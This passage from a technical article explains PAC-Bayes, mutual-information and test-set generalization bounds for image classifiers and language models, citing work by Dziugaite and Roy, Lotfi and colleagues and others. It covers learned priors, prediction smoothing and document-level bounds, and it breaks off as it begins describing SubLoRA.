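With continuous weights, P and Q are usually Gaussian. If the prior for each of d weights has mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and the posterior has a vector of means μ and standard deviation s, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \frac{\|\mu\|^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{d}{2}\left[\frac{s^2}{\sigma^2} + \log\frac{\sigma^2}{s^2} - 1\right].$$

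The first term charges for moving the weights away from the prior mean, and the second for specifying them more precisely than the prior does. Here is the cost of a single weight with σ = 1 and posterior mean 1:

| Posterior standard deviation s | KL in nats | KL in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 1.18 |
| 0.1 | 2.31 | 3.33 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 6.64 |

Once s is small, each further decimal digit of precision adds about 2.3 nats to the KL divergence. A weight that can keep its prior distribution without harming the predictions adds nothing.

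If each of the 471,000 parameters in Dziugaite and Roy's network added 2.31 nats to the KL divergence, the total would be about 1.1 million nats, or 20 per training image, and the bound would be vacuous. The actual KL divergence was 5,144 nats, an average of 0.011 per parameter. So most weights stayed close to their prior distributions, and the predictions depended on only a small amount of information about them.

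Dziugaite and Roy centered the prior on the network's random starting weights instead of on zero, which improved the bound a great deal. Their reason was that reordering the 600 hidden units leaves the network's function unchanged, so every solution has 600! equivalent copies. If the prior treats the copies alike, spreading the posterior evenly over them could reduce the KL divergence by up to log 600!, or about 3,240 nats, but nobody knows how to compute the KL divergence of such a mixture. Random starting weights already favor one ordering, and training seldom reverses it, so a prior centered there avoids much of the extra KL divergence from singling out one copy.

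### Randomized predictors, single draws and fixed models

The theorems above bound the average risk R(Q), which is the risk of a predictor that draws new weights from Q for every prediction. People rarely use a network this way. Some hypotheses under Q can be much worse than the average, but the average limits how many. If the average risk is at most 0.161, at most half the draws can have a risk of 0.322 or more.

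A different theorem covers one draw from Q that the user then keeps. For a loss between 0 and 1, a number λ > 0 fixed in advance and any rule that turns samples into posteriors, Alquier proves that

$$R(h) \;\le\; \hat R(h) + \frac{\lambda}{8m} + \frac{\log\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}}{\lambda}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ over both the sample and the draw of h. Researchers call such bounds "disintegrated". The log ratio at the drawn hypothesis replaces its average over Q, which is the KL divergence. An unlucky draw can therefore have a looser bound than the average would suggest, or no valid bound at all.

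If training starts from random weights, the trained network is a random draw. Alquier describes how Clerico and colleagues used this by taking the distribution of the starting weights as the prior and the distribution of the weights that gradient descent reaches from them as the posterior. Their bound covers the trained network with no added noise. The difficult part is finding an upper limit on the log ratio.

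Neither theorem bounds the risk of a fixed network that someone picks out of Q, such as the one whose weights are the means of a Gaussian. Under a continuous Q, any single network has probability zero, so its risk has no effect on the average. Dziugaite and Roy's bound therefore doesn't apply to the network they originally trained, even though that network lies well inside the region that Q covers.

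One way to get a deterministic predictor is to average the outputs of all hypotheses under Q. If the loss is convex in the prediction, this predictor has risk at most R(Q). For classification, the Q-weighted majority vote has risk at most 2R(Q), because the vote is wrong only where hypotheses with at least half of Q's weight are wrong.

Leblanc and Germain (2025), in *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization*, look for something more general. (The paper appeared in October 2025 as *A Framework for Bounding Deterministic Risk with PAC-Bayes*.) They take a particular classifier h and divide the inputs into those it gets right and those it gets wrong. Let a be the average error rate of Q on the inputs that h gets right, and b its average error rate on the inputs that h gets wrong. Then R(Q) = bR(h) + a(1 − R(h)), and solving for R(h) gives

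$$R(h) = \frac{R(Q) - a}{b - a}.$$

If R(Q) is 0.12, a is 0.05 and b is 0.75, then R(h) is 0.10. The factor-of-two rule would give only 0.24.

Nobody knows a and b exactly, so a usable bound needs lower limits on both. If those limits are estimated from the sample, the bound holds only for an h fixed in advance. For majority votes, Leblanc and Germain derive limits from the voting weights alone, and these hold for every h. For example, with three voters of equal weight, the vote is wrong only if at least two of them are wrong, so b is at least 2/3 and the factor of two drops to 1.5. In general, the limit on b depends on how evenly the weights can be split into two groups.

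On all 12 datasets they tested, their bounds were at least as tight as those from five other methods, and often about twice as tight. The tighter bounds sometimes came with lower accuracy, because they adjust the voting weights to prevent even splits. On MNIST, with votes among 200 decision trees, their best bound was 23.6 percent for a classifier with a test error of 22.6 percent. The factor-of-two method gave a looser bound of 26.9 percent, but its classifier had a test error of only 8.0 percent, so most users would prefer it. Leblanc and Germain leave neural networks to future work, so for a single large network with fixed weights, the point mass remains the simplest way to get a guarantee.

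### How the bounds for image classifiers became informative

In 2002 Langford and Rich Caruana computed PAC-Bayes bounds for networks with two hidden units. They found Q by testing how far each weight could move before the training error rose. This method fails in large networks, where changing a single weight often has a negligible effect.

Dziugaite and Roy instead adjusted all the means and variances of a Gaussian Q together, by gradient descent on the bound itself. Their task was a two-class version of MNIST, in which the network distinguishes the digits 0–4 from 5–9. They first trained each network normally and then spent 200,000 steps optimizing the bound. For six networks, the bounds on the error rate were between 16.1 and 22.3 percent. The randomized networks had test errors of 3.2 to 3.5 percent, and the original networks 1.3 to 1.8 percent. The bounds were at least four and a half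 times the randomized networks' test errors, but they grew only slowly with network size. The largest network had seven times as many parameters as the smallest, and its bound was 22.3 percent, compared with 17.0 percent for the smallest.

Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, compressed MobileNet, a small image network, to 452 kilobytes by removing two thirds of its weights and quantizing the rest. They then added Gaussian noise to the remaining weights, with a variance small enough not to harm the predictions. Accounting for this robustness to noise reduced the effective size to 350 kilobytes. The resulting bounds on ImageNet error were 96.5 percent for the top guess and 89 percent for the top five guesses. The pruned network's validation error was about 40 percent.

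A 96.5 percent bound is barely informative, since random guessing among 1,000 categories has an error rate of 99.9 percent. Even this result depended on which form of the theorem Zhou and colleagues used. They used a bound by Olivier Catoni that, like the small-kl bound, stays below 1 when the KL divergence per data point is large. The square-root form would give a value above 1.2 for the same effective size. For a small network on the full ten-digit MNIST task, their bound was 46 percent.

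They also tested whether overfitting makes a network harder to compress. They trained a 56-layer network on CIFAR-10 with different shares of random labels and then removed weights. Removing half the weights barely reduced training accuracy in any of the networks. As they removed more, accuracy fell faster in the networks that had fitted more random labels.

Another group made the bound the training objective from the start. *PAC-Bayes with Backprop* (2019) reported tight results on MNIST, but in early trials on CIFAR-10 the bounds were three times the test error. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues developed the approach in *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* (2020). Alquier reports that the tightest of the bounds they compared was one by Thiemann and colleagues. For every λ between 0 and 2,

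$$R(Q) \;\le\; \frac{\hat R(Q)}{1-\lambda/2} + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \log\frac{2\sqrt m}{\delta}}{m\,\lambda\,(1-\lambda/2)}.$$

The right-hand side has no square root, so training can reduce it by adjusting Q and λ in turn. For MNIST, Alquier gives a bound of 2.79 percent and a test error of about 2 percent. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* lists a bound of 1.5 percent for the same work, presumably for a different network. On CIFAR-10 it lists a bound of 16.7 percent.

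That 2022 paper, by Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, used the restricted training and compression that they later applied to language models. The posterior is a point mass, so the bounds apply to one fixed network. The best bound limits the error on CIFAR-10 to 16.6 percent with 95 percent confidence. For ImageNet the bound is 40.9 percent, less than half of what Zhou and colleagues obtained. These bounds look far better than those of 2017 and 2018, but they depend on priors learned from data, as do the best results of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues.

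### Priors learned from part of the data

Choosing a prior without any data means predicting where training will end up. *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (2020) calls this "a wild guess". But the prior may depend on data that isn't used to compute the bound, so one can split the sample in two, train a network on the first part, center the prior on its weights, and compute the bound on the second part. Seeger used this method for Gaussian processes in 2003.

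*Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) states the small-kl bound for this case. If the second part has m₂ data points, the right-hand side becomes

$$\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_1) + \log\frac{2\sqrt{m_2}}{\delta}}{m_2},$$

where P₁ is the prior learned from the first part. The empirical risk is also computed on the second part only, but Q may depend on both parts. A larger first part gives a better prior and a lower KL cost, but it leaves fewer data points in the denominator. *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (2020) shows that the exchange can be worthwhile even if one could otherwise choose the best possible data-free prior, and that it can turn a vacuous bound into a non-vacuous one.

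*Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2018) proves that a prior may even use the whole sample, provided that no single data point affects it much. Specifically, replacing one data point must change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^η. The right-hand side of the small-kl bound then grows by roughly η²/2, plus a smaller term. With η = 0.1, the first term is about 0.005.

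### How much of the tightness comes from the data set aside

Suppose someone trains a network on half of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, uses it as the prior, and leaves it unchanged. Q then equals P, so the KL term is zero. With δ = 0.05, the square-root form adds 1.3 percentage points to the error on the other 25,000 images. The PAC-Bayes theorem has no advantage here, because those images are a held-out test set for this network and Hoeffding's inequality would add only 0.8 points.

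Real results can come close to this case. Alquier describes a recurring criticism that the learned prior is already so good that the posterior hardly differs from it. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) observes that on tasks like CIFAR-10 the approach amounts to a train–test split with added complexity. In 2022, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues checked this by measuring the error of the learned prior alone on the rest of the training data and applying Hoeffding's inequality. The resulting bound was competitive with earlier bounds that used learned priors, and sometimes better.

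They also published bounds with data-free priors, which allow a rough comparison. The last column below shows the share of the total improvement over random guessing that appears only when the prior is learned.

| Dataset | Random guessing | Data-free prior | Learned prior | Share due to learned prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 11.6% | 1.4% | 12% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90% | 32.8% | 10.1% | 28% |
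| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 58.2% | 16.6% | 57% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99% | 94.6% | 44.4% | 92% |
| ImageNet | 99.9% | 93.5% | 40.9% | 89% |

On simple images, most of the bound's strength comes from the network's description length. On the three harder datasets, more than half comes from the learned prior, and on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet nearly all of it does. With Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues' method, a data-free prior gave a CIFAR-10 error bound of 90.0 percent, which is the error rate of random guessing, so all of the improvement to 16.7 percent came from the learned prior.

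A bound with a learned prior is still a valid guarantee, and Alquier finds such results encouraging because they show that very tight bounds are possible. But the KL term measures only the change from prior to posterior, so it doesn't explain why the network trained on the first part of the data generalized, which the bound was supposed to help explain. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues therefore consider data-free bounds more informative, even though they are looser. Their bounds still reflect structure in the data, since shuffling the pixels of every image loosens the bound and starting from a pretrained network tightens it.

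*Position* (2025), a critique of generalization measures for deep learning, questions the data-free bounds too. It notes that the original networks often have almost no training error, while the compressed ones can have a lot, so a tight bound may reflect the compression method more than the reason the original network generalizes. It also finds that the KL divergence stays almost flat as the training set grows, and argues that a good measure should reflect how the problem changes with more data. The second objection seems weaker. If a network learns much the same rule from 20,000 images as from 50,000, its description need not grow, and the complexity term still shrinks because m is in the denominator.

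## What it means to evaluate a bound from a single sample

Wilson calls PAC-Bayes and countable hypothesis bounds "fully empirical, non-asymptotic" and says they "can be evaluated using a single sample". He considers this essential for working out how much of a model's behavior the theory explains. Many well-known bounds lack at least one of these properties.

A bound is empirical if anyone with the sample, the model and the choices made beforehand can compute its right-hand side. Wilson's recipe for the countable hypothesis bound is to train a model with any optimizer, measure its average loss on the sample and the size of the stored file, and put both numbers into the formula. A bound is non-asymptotic if it holds at every sample size, not just in the limit of unlimited data, and every constant is given as a number.

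### What "single sample" means

In statistics a sample is a whole dataset, and this is what Wilson means. A researcher with one dataset of m data points can compute the bound without collecting a second dataset or training a second model. Hellström, Durisi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Bounds*, observe that in practice people may have only one training set. They consider a guarantee that holds for most draws of the data arguably more relevant than one about the average over draws. (Their term "single-draw" is narrower. It refers to one dataset together with one hypothesis drawn from the posterior, as in the disintegrated bounds.)

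Machine learning researchers also use "sample" to mean one data point, and the phrase is false in that sense. With m = 1 and δ = 0.05, the complexity term for an error rate is 1.22, even for a model fixed beforehand. An exact calculation gives a slightly better bound of 95 percent on the model's error rate if it gets its one data point right.

One long stream of text, such as a book, might also count as a single sample. Its tokens depend on one another, so Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply to them, and treating the whole stream as one independent data point gives m = 1 again. A martingale theorem can still give a bound, because it allows each token to depend on the text before it.

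### Oracle bounds and asymptotic bounds

Alquier contrasts empirical bounds with oracle bounds, which have the form

$$R(\hat h) \;\le\; \inf_{h} R(h) + r_m(\delta).$$

Here ĥ is the hypothesis that training selects, and the remainder $r_m(\delta)$ shrinks to zero as the sample grows. The infimum is the lowest population risk that any hypothesis in the set can reach. Because its value is unknown, nobody can compute the right-hand side.

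An empirical bound gives a statement such as "the error rate is at most 0.12, with probability at least 0.99". Alquier notes that this does not show whether a larger sample would lower the 0.12 or whether the hypothesis set allows nothing better. Oracle bounds are the right tool for that question because they limit how much worse the trained model can be than the best one available. Alquier also recommends proving an oracle bound for any new method, as the best way to ensure it has a chance of producing small empirical bounds.

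Some bounds contain unspecified constants. Hellström and colleagues state the VC bound "for some constants", so it shows how the gap shrinks with m but doesn't give a numerical value.

Bounds based on algorithmic stability depend on the largest change in loss that removing one training example could cause, over every possible dataset. One dataset isn't enough to compute that maximum, so these bounds require a proof that limits it for the training algorithm. Such proofs exist for linear regression and support vector machines.

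The usual error bar on a test score is asymptotic, because it treats the average loss as if it had a Gaussian distribution. Langford shows that this can mislead when errors are rare. If a classifier makes no errors on 100 test examples, the estimated variance is zero, so the Gaussian interval has zero width. An exact binomial calculation with δ = 0.05 gives an upper bound of 3.0 percent. The two methods nearly agree when errors are common. For 38 errors in 100, the exact 90 percent interval runs from 0.30 to 0.47, and the Gaussian interval from 0.30 to 0.46.

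### Mutual-information bounds

Another family of bounds measures how much a trained model reveals about its training data. Xu and Raginsky proved the best-known one in 2017, and Nadjahi, Greenewald and colleagues (2024) restate it in *Slicing Mutual Information Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks*. For an error rate, it is

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[R(h) - \hat R(h)]\,\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{I(h;S)}{2m}},$$

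where S is the sample and I(h;S) is the mutual information between the sample and the trained model, in nats. The formula looks like the countable hypothesis bound with I(h;S) in place of log 1/P(h), but both sides are averages over all the samples that the source could have produced.

On the left, the average gap may differ greatly from the gap for the dataset at hand. An average of 0.05 is compatible with a gap of 0.5 on one dataset in ten and no gap on the rest. On the right, the mutual information is an average KL divergence:

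$$I(h;S) = \mathbb{E}_S\big[\mathrm{KL}(Q_S\|M)\big].$$

$Q_S$ is the distribution of models that training produces from the sample S, and M is the mixture of these distributions over all possible samples. *Generalization Bounds via Information Density and Conditional Information Density* (2020) points out that M is intractable because it depends on the unknown data source.

Estimating I(h;S) from repeated experiments isn't realistic for a large model, since every draw of h takes a complete training run, as Nadjahi and colleagues note. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester, 2018) also proves that a lower bound on mutual information estimated from N observations can't exceed the order of log N if it is to hold with high confidence for every distribution. Confirming a value of 100 nats would take around 10⁴³ observations, ignoring constants. A generalization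 bound needs an upper bound on mutual information instead, but the theorem shows that a realistic number of observations reveals little about large values.

The mutual information can even be infinite for a method that plainly generalizes. *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) gives the example of estimating the mean of Gaussian data by the sample average. One number from a continuous distribution carries infinite information, so the bound becomes useless if the method's output reveals a single data point.

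The conditional version in that paper avoids this by starting from two datasets. For each training example, a coin flip decides which dataset supplies it, and the bound depends on how much information the model reveals about the coin flips. Revealing one data point then adds only one bit. However, Nadjahi and colleagues object that the second dataset could have been used as a test set, which would have given a better estimate directly.

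A fixed prior P makes the original version computable, because for any P

$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[\mathrm{KL}(Q_S\|P)\big] = I(h;S) + \mathrm{KL}(M\|P) \;\ge\; I(h;S).$$

M is therefore the best prior on average, and a PAC-Bayes prior is a substitute that people can write down. PAC-Bayes bounds also use the divergence for the observed sample instead of the average over samples. Nadjahi and colleagues instead trained networks in random low-dimensional subspaces, where mutual information is easier to estimate. They obtained non-vacuous bounds for neural networks, which this approach could not previously provide, though they acknowledge that PAC-Bayes bounds with learned priors are tighter.

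### Assumptions that nobody can check from the sample

All the inputs to Wilson's recipe can be measured, but the theorem also depends on assumptions. Langford writes that the only unverifiable assumption in his account is that the examples are independent draws from one distribution. His example is rain forecasting, where the assumption is reasonable for well-separated days but not exactly true. For text, the corresponding assumption is that documents are independent, or that tokens have whatever dependence structure the theorem allows.

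Counting duplicated documents as independent makes the complexity term too small. In the earlier example with 10 million documents and a million-bit code, the term was 0.19. Suppose the collection really consists of 1 million independent documents, each copied ten times. The copies leave the average loss unchanged, but the correct complexity term is 0.59, the value for 1 million documents. Using m = 10 million would give less than a third of that value, and no theorem would justify the result.

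Duplicates don't invalidate the bound if they come from independent draws. If a license notice is very common on the web, independent draws will include it many times, and the population risk gives it the same weight. The bound fails when drawing one document leads to drawing others, for example when a crawler collects several mirrors of the same site. After the documents are shuffled, the two cases can look identical.

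Researchers can guarantee independence by treating a fixed corpus as the source and drawing documents from it at random. Duplicates in the corpus then don't violate independence. But the population risk becomes the model's average loss on that corpus, so the bound doesn't cover text outside it.

The sample also can't show whether the prior was fixed before anyone saw the data. Langford describes a bound as an exchange between a learner and a skeptical verifier, in which the learner hands over the prior before either of them sees the examples. Dated records can establish that order.

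Suppose a researcher uses a pretrained language model as part of the decoder, trains an update that takes 1,000 bits to describe, and computes the bound on 10 million web documents. The complexity term is only 0.006. The bound is valid only if the pretrained model was trained on other documents, but the complexity term would be the same even if the model had memorized these 10 million.

Separate web crawls often contain the same pages, so pretraining on a different crawl doesn't guarantee that the pretraining data excludes the text used to compute the bound. It is safer to compute the bound on text written after the pretrained model's release.

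If only a small part of the prior depends on the sample, researchers can include that part in the file. Many tokenizers, for example, consist of a list of merges that each join two existing tokens into a new one. A list of 50,000 merges takes at most about 1.6 million bits. If someone built the tokenizer from the sample, including the list would raise the complexity term of the million-bit model from 0.19 to 0.30.

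The population risk is the expected loss on text from the same source as the sample. If that source is web pages and users ask the model to summarize medical records, the bound doesn't limit the model's loss on those records. Suppose the bound on the error rate is 60 percent for web pages, but 30 percent of the text in use comes from elsewhere. Without further assumptions, the model could be wrong on all of that other text, so the overall error rate could be as high as 72 percent.

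### The held-out test set

*A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* (2025) describes training-set bounds as using the same data twice, first to train the hypothesis and then to evaluate the bound. A held-out test set is used only for the evaluation, so the bound for a hypothesis fixed in advance applies, with the n test documents as the sample. This bound adds $\Delta\sqrt{(\log 1/\delta)/2n}$ to the average test loss.

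For 10,000 documents and δ = 0.05, the added term is 0.0122 times the loss range. That is 1.2 percentage points for an error rate, or 0.23 bits per token for a log loss with a range of 19 bits. The term doesn't depend on the model's number of parameters or compressed size. A training-set bound on 10 million documents would have an equally small complexity term only if the whole model fit into about 4,300 bits, or roughly half a kilobyte.

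The test-set bound can be tighter still for right-or-wrong outcomes, because Langford's version uses the exact binomial distribution. *Sample Compression Unleashed* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2025) calls this version the tightest possible test-set bound if independence is the only assumption. If a model made no errors on 10,000 yes-or-no questions, the bound on its error rate would be 0.03 percent.

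The usual objection to test-set bounds is that test data can't be used for training. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues, 2025) reports that 10 to 35 percent of the data is typically set aside. Langford notes that for some learning problems, training on the held-out examples would have lowered the error rate from 0.5 to 0. In his experiments with small datasets, a training-set bound that used all the data was sometimes better than a test-set bound that used a fifth of it.

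Test-set bounds are hard to beat even with little data. Foong (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, considered datasets of around 30 points. On artificial tasks simple enough to optimize both the prior and the form of the bound, PAC-Bayes was competitive with a commonly used test-set bound, but the sharpest test-set bounds gave better guarantees. For a language model, holding out a test set also removes little training data, since 10,000 documents out of 10 million is 0.1 percent.

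A test set gives a weaker bound if people use it to choose between models. Picking the best of 1,000 checkpoints by test score requires a union bound over all of them, which raises the term added to the measured error rate from 1.2 to 2.2 percentage points. Test documents that duplicate training text cause a larger error. Suppose a model gets 60 percent of tokens wrong on new documents but only 10 percent on documents it has memorized, and a fifth of the test set duplicates training text. The measured error rate will be about 50 percent, which is 10 points below the rate on new documents, and the added term covers only 1.2 of them.

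### Testing each batch before training on it

If training goes through the data only once, every document is new to the model. The model's loss on a batch before it updates on that batch is therefore a test result, and the batch still contributes to training afterwards. *Beating the Hold-Out* (Blum, Kalai and Langford) calls this progressive validation and compares it to online-to-batch conversion, which turns algorithms for learning from a stream into algorithms that output one predictor.

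In progressive validation, the i-th hypothesis learns from an initial training set and the first i − 1 test examples, and is then tested on the i-th example. The average of these test losses provably obeys the same Hoeffding bound as the average loss on a held-out set with that many examples. The losses aren't independent, since earlier examples affect later hypotheses, but the proof requires only that each example be independent of the hypothesis it tests. A second pass through the data would violate this condition, as would a duplicate of an earlier document.

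The guarantee covers a predictor that picks one of the intermediate models at random each time it makes a prediction. Log loss is convex in the predicted probabilities, so the guarantee also covers a predictor that averages the probabilities of all the intermediate models. The guarantee doesn't cover the final model or a model made by averaging their weights. The final model is usually better than the earlier ones, but this is an expectation about training that the theorem doesn't prove.

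Starting the average late in the run excludes the poor early models but leaves fewer test results. The table compares the options for a run on about 10 million documents, with δ = 0.05.

| Method | Documents in the bound | Added to the error rate | Predictor covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out test set | 10,000 | 0.012 | The final model |
| Progressive validation, end of the run | 10,000 | 0.012 | A random choice among the last models |
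| Progressive validation, whole run | 10 million | 0.0004 | A random choice among all models |
| Countable hypothesis bound, million-bit code | 10 million | 0.19 | The compressed model |

In an artificial problem where accuracy jumps once there are enough examples, Blum and colleagues found that progressive validation produced much better predictors than a held-out set because it left more data for training. That advantage is tiny for a language model whose held-out set is 0.1 percent of its documents. A held-out set is the better choice for someone who wants a guarantee for the final model.

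### What a bound on the training data adds

A better proof wouldn't close the gap between 0.012 and 0.19. Langford constructs learning problems in which the exact binomial form of the countable hypothesis bound fails with probability at least δ − δ², or 0.0475 for δ = 0.05, so no bound that uses only the sample size, the training error, the prior and δ can be much tighter in general. In his construction, each hypothesis relies on a different feature and the features' errors are independent, so the best training score may be due to luck. If all the hypotheses were instead identical, the test-set formula would apply even to training data. Real networks presumably lie between these extremes, since many settings of the weights make mostly the same errors.

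Sample compression is another way to use one dataset both to train a model and to evaluate its bound. Bazinet and colleagues train with a procedure called Pick-To-Learn, which repeatedly adds the example with the highest loss to a small training subset and retrains, stopping when the model gets every remaining example right. The remaining examples act as a test set, and the bound includes a penalty for specifying which examples are in the subset. With 10,000 examples, a subset of 50 gives a bound of about 3 percent on the error rate, while a subset of 500 gives about 19 percent. The number of parameters doesn't affect the bound, but retraining this many times would be impractical for pretraining a large language model.

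A training-set bound also depends on the prior, and it can be tight only if the prior gives enough weight to predictors that do well. Picard-Weibel and colleagues illustrate this with 500 data points and two predictors, one that makes no errors and one that is wrong half the time. If the prior gives them equal weight, the PAC-Bayes bound is 6.2 percent, even though the average error under the prior is 25 percent. If the prior instead puts all its weight on a single predictor with 10 percent error, the bound is 15.5 percent. They prove that, for most PAC-Bayes bounds in the literature, the best achievable value depends only on how the prior distributes its weight over levels of empirical risk.

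The prior weight needed can be extremely small. In the million-bit example, the trained model's prior weight is about 2^(−1,000,000), yet the complexity term is only 0.19. A test score doesn't depend on the prior, so it can't show whether a short description of the model exists.

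## Documents as independent data points: the first bounds for language models

Lotfi and colleagues presented the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models at a NeurIPS workshop in December 2023. They posted the paper as a preprint on 28 December and published the final version at ICML in July 2024. All their models use the 2019 GPT-2 architecture.

The first bounds for language models start from the countable hypothesis bound, whose proof needs independent data points and a loss with a finite range. But the tokens in a text depend on one another, and the log loss has no upper limit. Language models also have far more parameters than the image classifiers in earlier work, so an ordinary model file is much too long to give a useful bound.

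### A document as one data point

Lotfi and colleagues handle dependence between tokens by averaging the log loss over a stretch of text and treating that average as the loss on one data point. They apply Hoeffding's inequality only to these averages, so the tokens within a stretch may depend on one another in any way.

The workshop paper uses chunks that each fill one context window, the 1,024 tokens the model can process at once. Two chunks of the same article aren't independent, since they are likely to share a subject and style. It is safer to treat whole documents as the independent data points, and the bounds are now known as document-level bounds.

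The training text was OpenWebText, an open imitation of the unpublished corpus that OpenAI used for GPT-2. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Open Web Text Corpus* (2019), its makers collected pages linked from Reddit and removed those that were not in English, shared too many five-word sequences with another document, or had fewer than 128 tokens. This left 8,013,769 documents. In *OpenWebText*, sytelus counts 9.04 billion tokens using GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, or about 1,130 per document.

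Removing near-duplicates helps to justify the independence assumption, though two newspapers' reports of the same event can both remain.

Averaging by document also changes the quantity being bounded, because every document has the same weight. A token in a 128-token notice counts almost nine times as much as a token in a document of average length. The sample size m is 8 million documents instead of 9 billion tokens. Counting context windows would raise m to about 8.8 million and lower the complexity term by only 5 percent.

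*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), which applies related theory to language models, calls the need for independent data points "a severe theoretical weakness" for language. It also treats each context window as one data point, on the grounds that a training program can draw windows independently even if the internet didn't produce them that way. Lotfi and colleagues' program did draw its windows at random, eight at a time. But when the independence comes from the program, the guarantee applies only to the text the program draws from.

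Document length does not appear in Lotfi and colleagues' complexity term, so longer documents don't tighten the bound. Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, derive bounds that depend on both the number of documents and their length. Their derivation assumes that each next-token probability is the product of two factors. One is the same for all text, and a model has to learn it from many documents. The other changes from document to document, and a model can learn it only from the document at hand. Lotfi and colleagues need no such assumption about how people write, only that the documents are independent draws from one source.

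### Prediction smoothing

A language model can give a token a probability very close to zero, which makes its loss on that token very large. Such losses may be too rare to appear in the sample and still dominate the population risk. We can't rule this out from any finite sample unless something limits the size of the losses.

Lotfi and colleagues limit them by changing the model. If $p_\theta$ is the probability from the trained network, the smoothed model uses

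$$p_h(x_i \mid x_{<i}) = (1-\alpha)\,p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}) + \frac{\alpha}{V},$$

where α is a number between 0 and 1. This is prediction smoothing. Since $p_\theta$ lies between 0 and 1, the smoothed probability lies between α/V and 1 − α + α/V. The loss on a token is therefore at most $\log_2(V/\alpha)$ and at least $-\log_2(1-\alpha+\alpha/V)$. Subtracting the lower limit from the upper one gives the loss range:

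$$\Delta = \log_2\frac{V}{\alpha} + \log_2\!\left(1-\alpha+\frac{\alpha}{V}\right) = \log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{(1-\alpha)V}{\alpha}\right).$$

An average of losses in this interval also lies in it, so Δ applies to whole documents too.

With α = 0.1 and V = 50,257, every loss lies between 0.15 and 18.94 bits, and Δ is 18.79. A token to which the network assigns a probability of one in a billion has a loss of 18.9 bits instead of 29.9. A token with a probability of one half has a loss of 1.15 bits instead of 1.

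A larger α narrows the loss range but makes the model worse at tokens it predicts well. The table shows both effects for a model stored in a 10-kilobyte file and a sample the size of OpenWebText, with δ = 0.05. The α values come from the list Lotfi and colleagues searched.

| α | Loss range Δ (bits) | Most that smoothing can add to a token's loss (bits) | Complexity term (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
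| 0.0001 | 28.9 | 0.0001 | 1.70 |
| 0.001 | 25.6 | 0.001 | 1.51 |
| 0.01 | 22.2 | 0.01 | 1.31 |
| 0.05 | 19.9 | 0.07 | 1.17 |
| 0.1 | 18.8 | 0.15 | 1.11 |
| 0.25 | 17.2 | 0.42 | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 15.6 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The sum of the last two columns is lowest, about 1.25 bits, at α = 0.05 and α = 0.1. The effect on the average loss is smaller than the figure in the third column, because smoothing lowers the loss on every token whose probability was below 1/V. More smoothing is better for a larger file, because the complexity term is proportional to Δ. Researchers can choose α after training, because it doesn't affect the network's weights.

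The top-k error needs no smoothing. It always lies between 0 and 1, and mixing in a uniform distribution leaves the ranking of the tokens unchanged.

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the largest possible spread of the losses. The average losses of real documents probably lie much closer together than 19 bits, but that doesn't tighten this version of the bound.

### Why 10,000 documents are enough

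Computing the empirical risk exactly would mean running the model on all 9 billion tokens, and doing so again for every setting under comparison. Lotfi and colleagues avoid this by drawing n documents at random from the sample and measuring the average loss on those, written $\hat R_n(h)$. With probability at least 1 − δ over both draws,

$$R(h) \le \hat R_n(h) + \Delta\sqrt{\frac{\log 1/P(h) - \log(s\delta)}{2m}} + \Delta\sqrt{\frac{-\log\big((1-s)\delta\big)}{2n}}, \qquad s = \frac{n}{n+m}.$$

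The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality twice. One application compares the population risk with the empirical risk on the full sample and may fail with probability sδ. The other compares the empirical risks on the full sample and the subsample and may fail with probability (1 − s)δ.

The last term doesn't contain the prior P(h). The subsample is drawn after training, so the proof needs no union bound over all hypotheses, just as with a held-out test set. The last term therefore shrinks quickly as the subsample grows. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it is 0.73 bits for 1,000 documents, 0.23 for 10,000 and 0.07 for 100,000.

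Evaluating all 8 million documents instead of 10,000 would improve the bound by less than a quarter of a bit, while the complexity term for a 10-kilobyte file is 1.1 bits. Lotfi and colleagues report that using the smaller sample reduces computation by a factor of 900. The uneven split of δ also has almost no effect on the bound, because it raises the logarithm in the middle term only from 3.0 to 9.7, compared with a description-length term of about 55,000.

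The subsample has to be independent of the model. Choosing the best of 576 combinations of settings on the same 10,000 documents would require a union bound that raises the last term from 0.23 to 0.41 bits. Drawing a fresh subsample for the chosen combination would avoid this increase.

### SubLoRA, step by step

With 8 million documents, a complexity term near 1 bit requires a file of about 10 kilobytes. GPT-2 small, the model with 124 million parameters, takes up about 25,000 times as much at 16 bits per weight. Compressing a normally trained model that far would destroy it. Lotfi and colleagues instead train a model that has far fewer adjustable numbers from the start, between 5,000 and 200,000. They call the method SubLoRA, short for subspace-enhanced low-rank adaptation, and write the weights as

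$$\theta = \theta_0 + \mathrm{LoRA}(Pw).$$

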